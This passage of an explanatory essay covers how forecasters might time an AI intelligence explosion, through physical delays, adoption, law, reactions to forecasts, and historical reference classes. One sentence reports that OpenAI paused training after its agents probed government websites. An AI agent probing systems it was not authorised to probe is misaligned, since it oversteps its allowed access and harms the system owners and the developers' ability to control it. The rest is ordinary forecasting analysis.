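An intelligence explosion in software could take place almost entirely inside a few companies' data centres. To predict when it would change ordinary life, a forecaster has to estimate how quickly people would start using the new systems and what else would have to change first.

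Some delays come from the physical world. Suppose that a new medicine takes four years of laboratory research and eight years of trials and approval. If AI makes the research a hundred times faster, the medicine still takes just over eight years to reach patients. Better AI might design shorter trials, but a one-month trial can't show side effects that take ten years to appear. Small physical tasks can also hold up an automated service. Observer mentions reports that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, pays delivery drivers to close the doors that passengers leave open.

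Adoption depends on whether people like a product as well as on what it can do. Observer reports that a trial letting Walmart customers buy goods inside ChatGPT had disappointing results, while about half of Walmart's app users tried the app's chatbot. Observer also claims that existing AI would take more than a decade to spread through institutions and labour markets even if all progress stopped, but gives no source for that figure, which could easily be too high or too low.

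Law can slow adoption, for example by requiring a doctor to sign every prescription, or speed it up by settling who pays for an AI system's mistakes. These delays might shrink as AI improves. Lifland thinks AI would soon begin to automate chip production and much of the wider economy. Partly for this reason, in December 2025 he gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within three years, higher than his model's estimate of 43%.

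A widely believed forecast of an intelligence explosion could also hasten or delay it, because people may act on the forecast. Fisher and Severini point out that people who think transformative AI is inevitable have a strong incentive to build it first. Others respond by trying to slow it down. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a statement in his newsletter warning that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress deliberately. The AI Futures Project has also published proposals for slowing AI development, and its forecasts could turn out wrong if those proposals succeed.

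Governments and companies can act on such warnings, and a model that tracks chips and algorithms cannot predict those decisions. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training again after its agents probed government websites.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues clarified that their dates assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. Their earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had been leaving slowdowns out. The new condition makes the forecast clearer but harder to score. If governments impose a two-year pause and the automated coder arrives in 2030, nobody can observe whether it would have arrived in 2028 without the pause.

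### Choosing a historical comparison

When a model depends on numbers that nobody can measure, a forecaster can ask how long similar changes took in the past. This requires choosing a *reference class*, the set of past cases that count as similar.

If AI resembles electricity, its effects will take decades. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but by the early 1920s American factories had electrified only slightly more than half of their machinery. Owners gained most from electric motors after redesigning their buildings and rearranging the work. The Industrial Revolution took longer still. For its first fifty years, British output per person probably grew by less than 1% a year, so people living through it might not have recognised it as a revolution.

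Extrapolating AI companies' revenue gives a much earlier date. The AI Futures Project calculated in late 2025 that if the companies' combined revenue kept growing about fourfold a year, it would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group acknowledged that every earlier fast-growing technology industry had levelled off. It thought AI might be an exception because AI could in principle do every kind of work, but this reasoning assumes what the forecast is supposed to establish.

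Even forecasters who choose the same past events can reach different conclusions. If only farming and industry count as transformations on the scale of a singularity, there have been two in about ten thousand years, a rate of roughly 2% per century, which makes another one soon very unlikely. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson measured the intervals between transitions by how much the economy grew instead of by years. He found that the world economy had grown a few hundredfold in each era, and about a hundred times faster in each new era than in the last. He thought this weakly suggested that another transition could come within a century, after which the economy might double in days.

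Hanson's method seems more reasonable than counting years, because people and ideas bring about such changes and there are far more of both now than in 5000 BC. But he had only two transitions to work from, and very rough output estimates for most of the period. The economist David Roodman later fitted a version of the feedback equation, with random shocks, to about twelve thousand years of world output. His median date for infinite output was 2047, even though growth in recent decades had been slower than his curve implied.
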